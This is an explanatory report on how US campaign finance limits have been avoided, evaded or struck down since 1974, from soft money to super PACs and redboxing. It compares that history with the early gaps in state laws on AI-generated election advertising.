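# How Campaign Finance Rules Were Circumvented, and What That Means for AI Election Rules

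## What it means to get around an election rule

US law limits how much people may give to candidates, and since 2019 a growing number of states have also regulated artificial intelligence (AI) in campaign material. Congress wrote the modern money limits in 1974, and the Supreme Court struck down part of them in 1976. Donors and campaigns have been finding lawful ways around the rest ever since. Most of the AI rules are only a few years old, but people have already got around some of them by similar means.

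Two cases from 2026 show how similar the methods of getting around election rules can be. In the 2025–26 cycle, an individual may give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election, or $7,000 for the primary and general elections together, according to the law firm Covington (2025). In January 2026, Elon Musk gave $10 million, more than 1,400 times the combined limit, to Fight for Kentucky, a super PAC supporting Nate Morris, a Republican running for the Senate in Kentucky (Steinhauser, 2026). A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on advertising for or against candidates as long as it gives them nothing and does not coordinate its spending with them.

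The AI case comes from Los Angeles. California's AB 2355, signed in September 2024, requires political committees to label certain advertisements that they make or alter with AI. In the spring of 2026, a filmmaker, Charlie Curran, made a series of AI videos supporting Spencer Pratt, a former reality-television star who was running for mayor. In one, Pratt is Batman and the sitting mayor, Karen Bass, is a version of the Joker. Pratt reposted many of the videos on his own accounts, according to the Miami Herald's *Batman, AI and the LA race* (2026). According to the National Law Review's *Don't California My Arizona* (2026), AB 2355 did not apply because individual supporters made the videos and the law covers only committees. Wendy Carrillo, who wrote the law as a state assembly member, called this a loophole that should be closed.

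An AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text, images or sound how to produce more of the same. Its provider is the company that makes it available, often as an online service where the company can monitor use and ban users. The provider of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download the model and run it where the provider cannot monitor it. A deepfake is realistic synthetic audio, image or video of a person saying or doing something they did not. Legal definitions differ, and the one in two other California laws covers media that a reasonable person would wrongly take for an authentic record of someone's speech or conduct. The Batman video is synthetic, but it is not a deepfake under that definition.

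### The four parts of a rule

Every election rule binds certain people, covers certain acts, applies at certain times and places, and depends on somebody to enforce it. Each of these can leave a way around the rule.

In both opening cases, the rule did not cover the person or group involved. The federal limit applies to gifts to a candidate, and a super PAC is not a candidate. AB 2355's central command begins "If a committee" (LegiScan, *Assembly Bill No. 2355*, 2024), and Curran is a filmmaker. Other states' laws cover different groups. A Wyoming Legislature survey (2024) contrasted Utah's law, which lists committees, parties and anyone else who uses a campaign contribution, with Oregon's, which is not restricted to particular entities. Many of the state laws cover only campaigns and leave out ordinary social media users, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026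 US midterm campaigns*. Covering more people closes that gap but is legally harder. Chris Micheli, a Sacramento lobbyist, told the Miami Herald that an individual's speech is harder to regulate than a candidate's.

AB 2355 may not cover what happened in the Los Angeles case. It applies when a committee "creates, originally publishes, or originally distributes" an advertisement, so a candidate who reposts someone else's video can argue that he did none of these things. The law also requires a label only when AI made the whole item and a reasonable person would wrongly think it authentic, or when AI altered real material so much that a reasonable person would understand it in a fundamentally different way. A reasonable person would not think the Batman video authentic, so Pratt's own committee could probably have made it and left off the label. Another of Curran's videos is harder to judge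 because it shows a synthetic Bass walking past a homeless encampment while talking about her accomplishments. For that video, who made it may matter. The same difficulty arises in Oregon, where the first test of the state's 2024 law depends on whether one man's use of AI required a disclaimer at all, OPB (2026) reported.

Limits on time and place leave simpler gaps. Many state laws apply only in the last 60 to 120 days before an election, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*, and a deepfake that appears a week before that window opens can keep circulating inside it. There is essentially no federal rule, so coverage depends on the state. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with election deepfake laws in June 2026, and the rest have none. Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026) reports that 28 of the 31 require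 disclosure and three (Maryland, Minnesota and Texas) prohibit some deepfakes outright.

Readers of election statutes tend to overlook who can enforce them and how large the penalties are. In most states, a candidate depicted in a deepfake can sue whoever paid for it, but in a few, including Maryland, only the state can act, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Arizona's law on deceptive deepfakes applies for 90 days before an election and sets a penalty of $10 a day for the first 15 days and $25 a day after that. An unlabelled deepfake that ran for all 90 days would cost its maker $2,025, a small expense for a serious campaign.

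### Avoidance, evasion and invalidation

People use the phrase "getting around the rules" for three different things. Avoidance means arranging one's conduct so that a rule does not apply to it, as with Musk's gift. Tax lawyers have long distinguished avoidance from evasion. An article in The Conversation describes the attitude of a company that avoids tax as "I am happy to show you everything that happened".

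Evasion means breaking a rule and hiding the breach. A donor who has reached the limit and pays friends to give in their own names is evading it. There may be AI cases as well. Bainbridge and Norton (2026), staff lawyers at California's campaign regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission, described complaints about campaign advertisements that used AI-altered images without the required disclaimer. Their paper, *Adoption of Proposed 18450.12 and Amendments to Regulation 18401*, named no committees. If the complaints are right, omitting the disclaimer both broke the rule and hid the breach, since the disclaimer is how viewers would have learned of the alteration.

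Invalidation happens when a court strikes down or blocks a rule, which leaves nothing to get around. The classic case is *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Supreme Court reviewed the limits Congress had set in 1974 on what people gave to candidates and on what candidates and outsiders spent. The Court upheld the limits on giving as a protection against corruption and struck down the limits on spending as a restriction of free speech. Courts are now reviewing AI election laws too. A federal court struck down California's AB 2839, which banned the distribution of deceptive AI election content, for violating the First Amendment. It also struck down AB 2655, which put duties on large platforms, because the law conflicted with a federal statute, and that second ruling is on appeal. Hawaii has lost a similar law in court, according to *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (Axios, 2026).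 *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal judge barred Montana's officials from enforcing the state's AI advertising law against one political committee and its organiser.

The distinction matters because the three problems have different remedies. Lawmakers can answer avoidance by redrawing a rule, and evasion with investigators, record-keeping and penalties. When a court invalidates a rule, they can only pass a narrower law or go without one. California's legislature had passed a law, AB 2839, that would arguably have covered the Pratt videos, but the court blocked it. Calling the videos a loophole would wrongly suggest that the legislature forgot about individuals. Super PACs are easily misclassified in the same way. Tabatha Abu El-Haj, a law professor, argues in the Scholars Strategy Network's *The Inevitable Limits of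 Campaign Finance Reform* that whatever Congress enacts, "big money will just move from one constitutionally protected channel to another". Her pessimism is at least as much about what the First Amendment leaves open as about donors' ingenuity, and better drafting would not solve that problem.

It often takes a court case to establish whether someone has legally avoided a rule or illegally evaded it. Tax Justice Network's *Tax avoidance and tax evasion* makes this point about tax schemes, and it applies to elections too. Pratt's campaign did not directly answer reporters who asked whether it had coordinated any of the videos with their makers. Curran has not disclosed who financed the Batman video, according to CBS News' *AI video featuring LA mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt sparks debate*. No public evidence shows that a committee paid. If one had, the argument that the makers were merely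 individuals would fail, and the only remaining question would be whether the videos looked authentic.

### The hydraulic claim

The best-known theory of why limits on political money disappoint comes from *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform*, by the law professors Issacharoff and Karlan (1999). They write that "political money, like water, has to go somewhere". The claim has two parts, and a reader can accept one without the other.

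The first half of their argument is about displacement. People spend on politics because they care about the result and believe that money affects it. Capping one kind of spending doesn't change that, so they spend in other ways. *Buckley* made this worse, they argue, by leaving candidates with unlimited demand for funds and a restricted supply. In their account, if the law caps donations to candidates, donors give to parties. If it caps donations to parties, the money goes to political action committees and independent spenders. If it caps those too, people who own newspapers and television networks can still use them to influence elections.

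The second half of the argument is that displaced money goes to groups that are accountable to fewer people. A candidate has to take positions on many issues and win a majority, and a party has reasons to stay near the middle, so both dilute what any one donor wants. A single-issue group doesn't face these pressures, and voters cannot remove it from office. It may also disclose less about its funding. Issacharoff and Karlan quote a Wisconsin state commission that saw a "two-tiered campaign process" emerging, with tightly regulated candidates and parties in one tier and unaccountable issue groups in the other.

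Their evidence is suggestive but thin. Independent spending in Wisconsin rose sharply after new contribution limits took effect in 1994. In 1998 Senator Russell Feingold of Wisconsin voluntarily restricted his own campaign's finances, started to fall in the polls, and won after the national Democratic Party and the Sierra Club ran advertisements on his behalf. Good Authority recounts a later case that fits both halves of their argument better. Colorado's voters passed contribution limits in 2002. Wealthy liberal activists then worked with the state Democratic Party to build a network of outside groups, which put millions of dollars into legislative races where donors had previously spent thousands. A *Denver Post* reporter spent about 100 hours trying to map the money in the 2010 races. But the activists wanted to win the statehouse and might have spent heavily without any limits, so the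 law better explains why the money moved through a tangle of groups than why there was so much of it.

Issacharoff and Karlan also mention a case that counts against the theory that limits push money into other channels. Minnesota's 1998 election for governor had strong spending limits, publicly funded debates and no independent spending, and Jesse Ventura, a former professional wrestler running for a minor party, won. They read this as a warning that well-funded groups will learn to spend independently next time. They may be right, but in that election the money did not go elsewhere. No evidence could refute the theory if outside spending after a limit confirms it and a lack of outside spending means only that it has yet to arrive.

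The displacement theory is wrong, or much too strong, if a new limit reduces total spending by the people it binds, counted across every channel and compared with similar states that kept their rules unchanged. American states are the natural place to test this because their limits differ. A rise in outside spending alone proves little, because campaign spending has been rising anyway. The theory's claim about accountability fails if money moves but voters can still see where it came from. Super PACs are an awkward case for that claim, since they must publicly disclose what they raise and spend (Political Law Briefing, 2025).

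The reasoning also suggests that the claim is probably weakest for donors who want access to an official and do not much care who wins. Issacharoff and Karlan acknowledge that independent spending can annoy even the candidate it supports, who loses some control of the campaign, and that many institutions give to both sides to stay in favour. They treat this reluctance to spend independently as temporary, but donors who mainly want access have less reason to pay for an outside group's television advertisement when the law blocks a direct gift.

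The analogy with AI also needs care because unlabelled AI content that appears outside a rule may be new rather than displaced by the rule. Musk's $10 million had to come from somewhere and could be spent only once, whereas a synthetic video costs little and a supporter can make one without anybody in the campaign asking.

### Three tests of a robust rule

A rule works against this kind of pressure only if it survives in court, it reduces the conduct it targets instead of moving it to another channel, and someone enforces it in time to matter.

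AB 2355 does fairly well on the first. The California staff lawyers presume that nobody has challenged it because it neither prohibits speech nor makes platforms liable, and because it covers a much narrower category of speech than the two laws that courts struck down. The lack of a challenge is weaker evidence than a win in court, but it is still some evidence.

The second test requires identifying the conduct that a rule aims to reduce. For a disclaimer law, that is the use of AI without a label, not all use of AI. In June 2026 Aric Nesbitt, then a candidate for governor of Michigan, released an AI advertisement in which he drives a tractor towards Governor Gretchen Whitmer, who has fallen. It ends with a synthetic version of the state's attorney general reading out the notice that Michigan law requires (Hermani 2026, *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?*). Some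 viewers were shocked, but the law worked as written. It would fail this test if Michigan's campaigns labelled their own advertisements while their allies flooded the same voters with unlabelled ones.

The third test is hard because the election sets a deadline. By May 2026, California's regulator had received allegations of AI misuse but had issued no formal violations. That month, its staff presented for discussion a draft rule clarifying when AB 2355 requires a label. They put it up for adoption only in August, almost two years after the governor signed the law and months after the Pratt videos had spread. Arizona's law tries to account for the deadline by requiring judges to rule on emergency requests within two business days when a candidate sues over a digital impersonation. However, the main remedy is a court declaration, which does not by itself take the video down.

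## How contribution limits moved money from candidates and parties to super PACs

After Watergate, Congress tried to cap every large payment in a federal campaign. Under the 1974 amendments to the Federal Election Campaign Act, an individual could give a candidate $1,000 per election, and could give all federal candidates and committees together no more than $25,000 a year. Congress also capped what candidates could spend, including their own money, and limited anyone else to $1,000 a year in spending "relative to a clearly identified candidate". On paper, the overlapping caps left donors few ways around them. The full scheme lasted about a year before the Supreme Court struck down the spending caps in *Buckley v. Valeo*.

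### What Buckley kept and what it struck down

The Court asked how much speech and how much corruption each limit prevented. The justices reasoned that a cap on contributions restricts the donor's own speech only slightly, because a contribution is mainly a sign of support and the candidate decides how to turn the money into advertisements. A large contribution may also come with an understanding about what the donor will get in return. The Court therefore upheld the contribution caps, and it also upheld the disclosure rules.

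A cap on spending directly reduces how much a person can say. In 1975 a full-page advertisement in one big-city newspaper cost almost $7,000, about seven times what the law let a citizen spend on a candidate in a year. The justices also thought independent spending would make a poor bribe, because the candidate has not arranged it and it "may well provide little assistance to the candidate's campaign". Defenders also argued that the limits stopped the rich from drowning out everyone else, but the Court called the idea of restricting some speakers to strengthen others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment".

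The Court's reading of the phrase "relative to" is less famous than other parts of the ruling, but it did nearly as much to shape what followed. The phrase was so vague that it was unclear which advertisements the $1,000 cap covered. The Court read it as covering only express advocacy, meaning messages that explicitly urge a vote for or against a candidate. A footnote gave examples, including "vote for", "elect" and "defeat", which lawyers call the magic words. The Court then struck down the cap anyway, partly because the narrower version would be so easy to avoid. It wrote that expecting otherwise would "naively underestimate the ingenuity and resourcefulness" of people who want to buy influence.

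But the Court kept the magic-words test after striking down the cap, even though it had predicted that sponsors would easily get around the test. The test still determined which independent advertisements a sponsor had to report, and in 1986 the Court applied it to the ban on election spending by corporations and unions.

### Soft money and issue ads

The limit on gifts to parties weakened next, without a court ruling. National parties also work to elect governors and state legislators, whose campaigns the federal limits do not cover. In 1978 the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces those limits, told the Kansas Republican Party that it could pay for part of a joint state and federal voter drive with money that was legal under state law but not federal law. National parties soon began collecting such money themselves. People in politics called it soft money, and called money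 raised within the federal limits hard money. In 1995 the FEC let parties use soft money for part of their issue advertising too.

According to the Supreme Court's 2003 opinion on soft money, the two major parties spent $21.6 million of it in 1984, or 5 percent of their total spending. That rose to $272 million in 1996 and $498 million in 2000, when it made up 42 percent of the total.

Outside groups took advantage of the magic-words test. In 1996, Citizens for Reform ran a television ad in Montana attacking the personal record of Bill Yellowtail, a House candidate. It ended, "Call Bill Yellowtail. Tell him to support family values." Because the ad asked viewers to call rather than vote, it legally counted as an issue ad. The sponsor could use corporate money, ignore the contribution limits and keep its donors secret.

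Both practices were avoidance in the strict sense. The parties had the regulator's permission and, from 1991, reported their soft-money donors. The issue groups ran their advertisements openly on television. Soft money depended on the official purpose of a payment and issue advertising on the choice of verb, and the spender controlled both labels.

### McCain-Feingold and the 527 groups

Congress responded in 2002 with the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act, usually called McCain-Feingold. It barred national parties from raising or spending soft money, however they described the payment. It also added a test for advertisements based on facts that rewording the script could not change. The FEC's *Statistical Summary of 24-Month Campaign Activity of the 2023-2024 Election Cycle* (2025) defines an electioneering communication as a broadcast, cable or satellite message that refers to a clearly identified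 federal candidate, targets that candidate's voters, and runs within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. Corporations and unions could no longer pay for these from their general funds. Congress also doubled the individual limit to $2,000 and tied it to inflation. In *McConnell v. FEC* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld nearly all of these changes.

A Hoover Institution essay written just after the ban passed predicted that the disruption would be temporary, because changing the rules does not "diminish the will to influence elections and politicians". Large gifts resumed within two years, but went to groups outside the parties.

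The groups took their name from section 527 of the tax code, which covers political organisations. Congress had restricted parties, corporations and unions, but a rich individual could still give any amount to an independent group unless it counted as a "political committee", which could take only $5,000 a year from each donor. The 527 groups argued that they were not political committees because their advertisements avoided the magic words. In 2004, George Soros gave more than $20 million to groups working against President George W. Bush, and the Texas homebuilder Bob Perry gave more than $4 million to Swift Boat Veterans for Truth, which attacked the war record of Bush's opponent, John Kerry.

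The FEC later decided that several 527 groups had broken the law, so they do not fit under avoidance as soft money does. It had declined to write a general rule for them before the 2004 election, but in settlements in 2006 and 2007 it concluded that some should have registered as political committees. Swift Boat Veterans paid $299,500. The Progress for America Voter Fund paid $750,000, less than 2 percent of the roughly $45 million it had raised to support Bush. This was not really evasion either, because the groups hid very little and reported their donors to the tax authorities. They took an aggressive legal position that the FEC rejected, and they paid small penalties well after the election.

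### Citizens United and SpeechNow

From 2007, it was mainly the courts that weakened the rules. Wisconsin Right to Life, an anti-abortion group, had wanted to run advertisements in 2004 asking people to tell their senators to oppose filibusters of judicial nominees. One of those senators, Russell Feingold, was up for re-election, so the advertisements fell under the law he had sponsored. In *FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life*, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the ban could apply only to an advertisement that nobody could reasonably read as anything but a call to support or oppose a candidate at the polls. Almost any script that mentions a bill has some other reasonable interpretation, so advertisers could again avoid the ban through careful wording, though it remained law.

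In January 2010, *Citizens United v. FEC* ended the ban on independent corporate spending in elections. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it on cable during the 2008 primaries. The Court held, five to four, that the government may not stop a corporation from using its own funds for independent expenditures or electioneering communications. The same reasoning applied to unions. The majority's key premise was that independent spending does not cause corruption or the appearance of it, whoever pays. The justices also upheld, eight to one, the rules requiring sponsors to identify themselves and disclose their spending.

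Many of the changes people attribute to *Citizens United* were not part of the ruling. It was illegal for corporations to give to candidates before the case, and it still is. Rich individuals could already buy their own advertisements because of *Buckley*, decided 34 years earlier. The ruling also left in place the $5,000 cap on gifts to a political committee, so after *Citizens United* alone, nobody could have written a $10 million cheque to a super PAC.

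Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court in Washington unanimously struck down the cap. SpeechNow.org was a group of individuals who planned only to buy independent advertisements, with no corporate money. Under the cap, a member could spend $1 million on an advertisement by himself but could not give the group more than $5,000 towards the same advertisement. The judges started from the Supreme Court's premise that independent spending cannot corrupt. They reasoned that gifts that pay only for independent spending cannot corrupt either, so the government has no reason to limit them. They left the duty to register and report donors in place, and the government did not appeal the decision on the cap.

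SpeechNow.org wanted money only from individuals. In July 2010, the FEC relied on both *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* to advise another group, Commonsense Ten, that it could also take unlimited sums from corporations and unions. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* (2013) traces super PACs to litigation after *Citizens United* and to the FEC's actions, and notes that *Citizens United* did not directly address them.

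Super PACs funded by rich individuals might have arrived even without *Citizens United*. Another appeals court, relying on *Buckley*, had struck down a similar cap in North Carolina in 2008. *Citizens United* added a premise broad enough to settle the question nationwide, and it gave super PACs access to corporate and union treasuries.

### Ten million dollars in five elections

The table shows where a donor with $10 million could legally put the money to help elect one Senate candidate.

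| Election | Within the limits | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | $25,000 a year to all federal candidates and committees | Advertisements that the donor buys in person |
| 1996 | $25,000 a year, as before | A party's soft-money account, or a group that runs issue ads |
| 2004 | $95,000 over two years | A 527 group that avoids the magic words |
| 2012 | $117,000 over two years | A super PAC, which may say "vote for" |
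| 2026 | $3,500 per election to each candidate, with no overall cap, and about $1 million a year to one party's national committees | A super PAC |

In 1976 almost all of the donor's money was already free of limits, but she would have had to hire an agency, approve the scripts and put her own name on the result, because she could not hand the job to professionals with a single large gift. By 1996 the party would do it for her if it mixed her money with hard money and kept to issue advertising. In 2004 she could no longer use the party, and giving to a 527 group carried some legal risk. Since 2010 she has been able to do it by writing one cheque to a super PAC. Elon Musk's $10 million gift to Fight for Kentucky is an example of the 2026 row. The group spent $7.5 million on advertising between 2 March and 10 May, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Nearly 30 percent of ad spending to-date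 is via streaming* (2026), an academic analysis of tracking data.

The limits in the middle column also loosened, but mainly for people who can afford to give to many recipients. In *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down the overall cap on what one person may give to all candidates and parties. Later that year, Congress let the national parties open extra accounts, with higher limits, for their conventions, buildings and legal costs. The limit on a gift to one candidate rose from $1,000 in 1976 to $3,500 today, but it fell after inflation, since the original $1,000 would be worth more than $5,000 now.

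### How much outside groups spend

Non-party groups spent about $70 million in the 2006 midterms and about $310 million in 2010, according to OpenSecrets, which compiles campaign filings. The later figures below come from the FEC, except those for 2014 and 2026, which come from organisations that work from FEC filings. The figures do not all cover the same races, and for 2026 the last column shows money raised, not spent.

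| Cycle | Independent spending | What it covers | Congressional candidates' own spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | Nearly $1.3 billion | All federal races, with electioneering communications | $1.85 billion |
| 2013–14 | $0.53 billion | House and Senate, without parties | $1.62 billion |
| 2021–22 | $2.26 billion | All federal races | $3.73 billion |
| 2023–24 | $4.43 billion | All federal races | $3.70 billion |
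| 2025–26 | $3.7 to $4.0 billion | House and Senate | $3.33 billion raised |

Independent spending in midterm elections rose from about a third of what congressional candidates spent in 2014 to about 60 percent in 2022. In 2026 it exceeded everything the candidates had raised by late October. The 2012 total is from the FEC (2013), and the 2014 total is the sum of the House and Senate figures in Ballotpedia's *Non-party independent expenditures in congressional elections*. The 2022 total is from the FEC's *Statistical Summary of 24-Month Campaign Activity of the 2021-2022 Election Cycle* (2023). For 2026, two small trackers disagree slightly. PaidForPolitics' *2026 races* (2026) gives $4.0 billion through 13 November, and Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) gives $3.69 billion.

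Judging by the totals, independent spending looks more like new money than money diverted from campaigns, though some donors surely would have given directly if the law had let them. Congressional candidates spent twice as much in 2020 as in 2012, with the contribution limits in force throughout. Their spending has since stayed at around $3.7 billion per cycle, while independent spending has kept climbing. Total advertising has also grown. Greenwood (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle*, reports that 2026 was the first midterm in which advertisers spent more than in a presidential cycle.

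Nearly all of the $4.43 billion spent in 2023–24 passed through the pooled funds that *SpeechNow* allowed. Super PACs and hybrid PACs (committees that keep a super PAC account alongside an ordinary, limited one) spent about $4.1 billion of it, and the parties spent $177.5 million. "Persons other than political committees", the FEC's category for individuals who buy their own advertisements and companies that spend directly, spent $86 million, or 2 percent. The direct spending that *Buckley* and *Citizens United* protected is therefore a small part of the total.

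Corporate money has grown but is still not the main source. Public Citizen (2026), a group that campaigns for tighter limits, put corporate political spending at $646 million so far in the 2026 cycle, 40 percent above the 2024 record, led by cryptocurrency, online betting and technology companies. By Semblen's count, the 25 largest individual donors to outside groups gave at least $1.03 billion. Some of the rest is untraceable because nonprofits that don't have to name their donors also give to super PACs.

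The shift is most visible in Senate races. By 10 May 2026, groups had paid for $314 million of the $508 million in Senate advertising, almost 62 percent. By mid-June they had spent $394 million, compared with the candidates' $210 million, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026). Groups' share tends to be higher early in a campaign, and the project had cautioned in *Groups account for over 60 percent of spending* that shares this large were "not without precedent this early in a campaign".

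In Texas, though, the groups' share rose after Labor Day. Groups paid for 82.5 percent of the more than $112 million spent on Senate advertising there from 8 to 27 September (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026), while the Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, spent almost nothing on advertisements himself. MAGA Inc., a super PAC associated with President Trump, reported a $10 million purchase in the race early that month (Boak, 2026, *Trump's first major midterm money move*). Another super PAC, Texas PAC, bought about $51 million of advertising (Texas Tribune, 2026).

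Elections for governor offer a rough test of whether the limits cause this. New Jersey and Virginia both elected a governor in November 2025, with no incumbent running. Groups paid for 63 percent of the advertising in New Jersey, which caps contributions, and 7 percent in Virginia, which does not. The Wesleyan Media Project's June figures cover 25 states. The groups' share ranged from 3 to 13 percent in the five that did not cap an individual's gifts to candidates for governor (Iowa, Oregon, Pennsylvania, Texas and Virginia), and the median in the other 20 was about a third.

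The hydraulic claim predicts this pattern, but the comparison is crude. It ignores how close each race was, and it was made too early in the year to capture most general-election spending. Limits alone also don't give groups a large role. In Illinois, which has limits, the share was 0.2 percent, and the governor is a billionaire who pays for his own campaigns.

### Hydraulics in reverse

Issacharoff and Karlan wrote about what happens when lawmakers tighten a limit. The law professor Michael Kang has described a "reverse hydraulic" effect, which starts when the law loosens. Once courts lift the limits on one route for political money, donors no longer need workarounds for those limits, and the limits that remain on other routes come under pressure.

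Since 2010, groups that once avoided the magic words to escape regulation have had less need to do so. Sponsors reported only $11.3 million of electioneering communications in 2023–24, compared with $4.43 billion of express advocacy. Voters gain some disclosure from this change, because super PACs must report their donors and the issue groups of the 1990s did not. But super PACs can still receive money from nonprofits that keep their own donors secret. Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* (2026) found that the four main congressional super PACs took $197.7 million from allied nonprofits between January 2025 and June 2026.

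Most of the pressure on the remaining limits has come from the parties, which complain that they must compete with groups that face no caps. The extra party accounts that Congress allowed in 2014 took in $318.7 million in 2021–22 and $446 million in 2023–24. Republican committees made a similar argument in *NRSC v. FEC*, their challenge to the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates. If Kang is right, a court that removes one limit weakens the case for the others, and a legislature may then remove those too.

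### Loopholes or rights

People who see these routes as loopholes start from a point the Court accepted in 1976, that a large gift can buy an official's gratitude. They argue that a candidate knows who paid for $10 million of advertising on his behalf, and has no reason to be less grateful because the money went to a separate committee. The $3,500 limit then binds a surgeon who would like to give $20,000, but not a billionaire who can pay for that advertising. Donors' behaviour also suggests that much political money is not meant to persuade voters. Issacharoff and Karlan cite a count of 109 House incumbents who had no opponent to advertise against in 1998 and still raised an average of $392,225 each.

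Those who think *SpeechNow* was wrongly decided can also cite the Supreme Court's own rulings. *Buckley* upheld the $25,000 yearly cap because it stopped donors from getting round the $1,000 limit by giving to committees that would support the same candidate. In 1981 the justices upheld the $5,000 cap on gifts to political committees for a similar reason. In 2003 they upheld the soft-money ban, relying on extensive evidence that parties had sold donors access to officeholders. The Court's 1976 guess that independent spending may do little for a candidate is also hard to defend for a race in which groups buy more than four-fifths of the advertising. On this view, *SpeechNow* rested on a factual claim about corruption that no court had properly tested, and a future court could correct the mistake.

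Bradley Smith and Joel Gora would reject the word "loophole". Smith chaired the FEC during the 2004 fight over 527 groups, and an organisation he founded helped to represent SpeechNow.org. Gora was one of the lawyers who argued against the limits in *Buckley*. A loophole is a gap in a rule that should have covered the conduct, and in their view the government should never have limited what citizens spend to praise or criticise politicians. Congress exempted newspapers, so a newspaper owner can support a candidate every day at any cost. Someone who doesn't own a newspaper has to buy space or airtime, and someone who can't afford that alone has to pool money with others. It is odd to call pooling money a trick if the other two are free speech.

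Smith's 1996 article, *Faulty Assumptions and Undemocratic Consequences of Campaign Finance Reform*, argues that contribution limits favour incumbents, who write the limits and need money least because voters already know their names. It argues that limits also favour rich candidates, since *Buckley* lets candidates spend unlimited amounts of their own money on their campaigns. The 2026 race for governor of California supports this second point. Tom Steyer, a billionaire, had put $154.3 million into his own advertising by 10 May, while his rival Matt Mahan had spent $7.2 million. Two outside groups, one supporting Mahan and one opposing Steyer, came closest to matching Steyer's spending, with about $45 million between them.

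An older example also shows a drawback of the limits. In 1968 a few wealthy donors, including the philanthropist Stewart Mott, gave Senator Eugene McCarthy the money to challenge President Lyndon Johnson over the Vietnam War. The 1974 limits would have barred those donations, and both McCarthy and Mott joined the lawsuit that became *Buckley*.

Both camps accept that the caps push large donors towards outside groups. Smith and Gora would fix that by lifting the caps on candidates and parties, while their opponents would limit what super PACs may take in. They disagree about whether independent spending buys favours. In *Citizens United* the Court settled that question for every case as a matter of law, which leaves reformers little room to offer evidence. In Maine, for example, voters approved a $5,000 cap on gifts to super PACs in 2024 by about three to one, and a federal judge blocked it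 the next year.

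## How super PACs and candidates work together without legal coordination

The Supreme Court left independent spending unlimited, reasoning that a candidate owes little for an advertisement he had no part in arranging. The limits on contributions to candidates therefore depend on what counts as coordination. The federal statute defines it broadly, treating spending as a contribution if the spender worked with or consulted the candidate, or if the candidate requested or suggested the spending. An individual can therefore spend only $3,500 per election in coordination with a candidate, and a super PAC, which may not contribute to candidates, can spend nothing. But the FEC applies a narrower test to advertising, and most cooperation between campaigns and super PACs meets the statute's definition but not the FEC's.

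### The coordination test

An advertisement counts as coordinated only if it meets all three parts of the test: payment, content and conduct. The payment part requires only that someone other than the candidate or party paid for at least some of the advertisement.

The content part of the test covers only certain kinds of advertising, which the FEC's *Coordinated communications* lists. An ad qualifies if it urges a vote for or against a candidate, or if it can't reasonably be read any other way. It also qualifies if it republishes a campaign's own material, or if it names a House or Senate candidate and runs in that candidate's state or district within 90 days before a primary or general election. For presidential candidates, the period starts 120 days before a state's primary and lasts until the general election.

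An ad meets the conduct part of the test if the campaign requested or suggested it, had a material part in decisions about it (such as the script, audience or timing), or told the sponsor about its plans or needs in a substantial discussion. An ad can also meet it if a vendor or former employee who worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days uses or passes on what they learned there. The campaign and the sponsor need not have agreed on anything.

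The eCFR's *What is a “coordinated communication”?* contains two exemptions that matter a great deal in practice. First, material involvement, discussions, and the use of shared vendors or former campaign staff do not count as coordination if the important information came from a public source. Second, a firm that works for both a candidate and a super PAC can protect itself with a firewall, a written policy that keeps the two teams from sharing information, unless there is specific evidence that information got through.

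Advertising in a 2012 House race in Virginia met all three parts of the coordination test. Tyler Harber managed the Republican's campaign while secretly directing a super PAC's $325,000 of advertising against the Democrat. The super PAC paid for the ads, the ads attacked a named House candidate in his own district during the autumn campaign, and his opponent's campaign manager made the decisions. That made the $325,000 an illegal contribution. Harber used an alias to hide his role, so this was evasion. He pleaded guilty in 2015, and a judge sentenced him to two years in prison, in what the Justice Department called the first criminal case of its kind.

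In the 2026 Senate race in Texas, Lone Star Rising PAC, whose main funder is the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman, ran an ad praising the Democratic candidate, James Talarico, for wanting to cap the cost of insulin and for fighting "puppet politicians". The ad meets the payment part of the test because a super PAC paid for it. It also meets the content part if it runs close enough to an election, because it names a Senate candidate in his own state. But Talarico's campaign had published those messages on its website, so the super PAC could use them without contacting the campaign. On the FEC's reading, the conduct part is therefore not met, and the ad does not count as coordinated.

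The content part of the coordination test also leaves out some ads that a campaign helps plan. Suppose a super PAC runs a television ad in June thanking a senator for his vote on a farm bill. His state held its primary in March, and his staff choose the stations. The ad does not urge a vote, reuse campaign material or fall within 90 days of an election, so it is not coordinated under the test. Videos that a group posts online without paying to place or promote them fall outside most of the content part at any time of year.

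### Redboxing

Political professionals call what Talarico's campaign did redboxing because campaigns often put the instructions inside a red box, as Bailey (2026) explains in the Mississippi Law Journal. According to NOTUS's *Democrats Embrace 'Redboxing' Loophole in Hot Congressional Races*, Talarico's page named Austin, San Antonio and Harlingen-McAllen as the Texas media markets whose voters mattered most. Lone Star Rising spent hundreds of thousands of dollars running its ad in those markets and in Dallas and Houston. Maura Sullivan, a Democrat running for the House in New Hampshire, asked for her name to come up in the first five seconds of any ad. An ad from the super PAC VoteVets took 11 seconds to mention her name, but it used several details from her page, as well as the page's phrase "new generation of leadership".

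During Montana's 2018 Senate race, Jon Tester's campaign posted a box asking for an attack on specific votes his opponent, Matt Rosendale, had cast on veterans' issues. Five days later, two super PACs released a six-figure ad citing each of those votes, Sharma writes in the Yale Law Journal.

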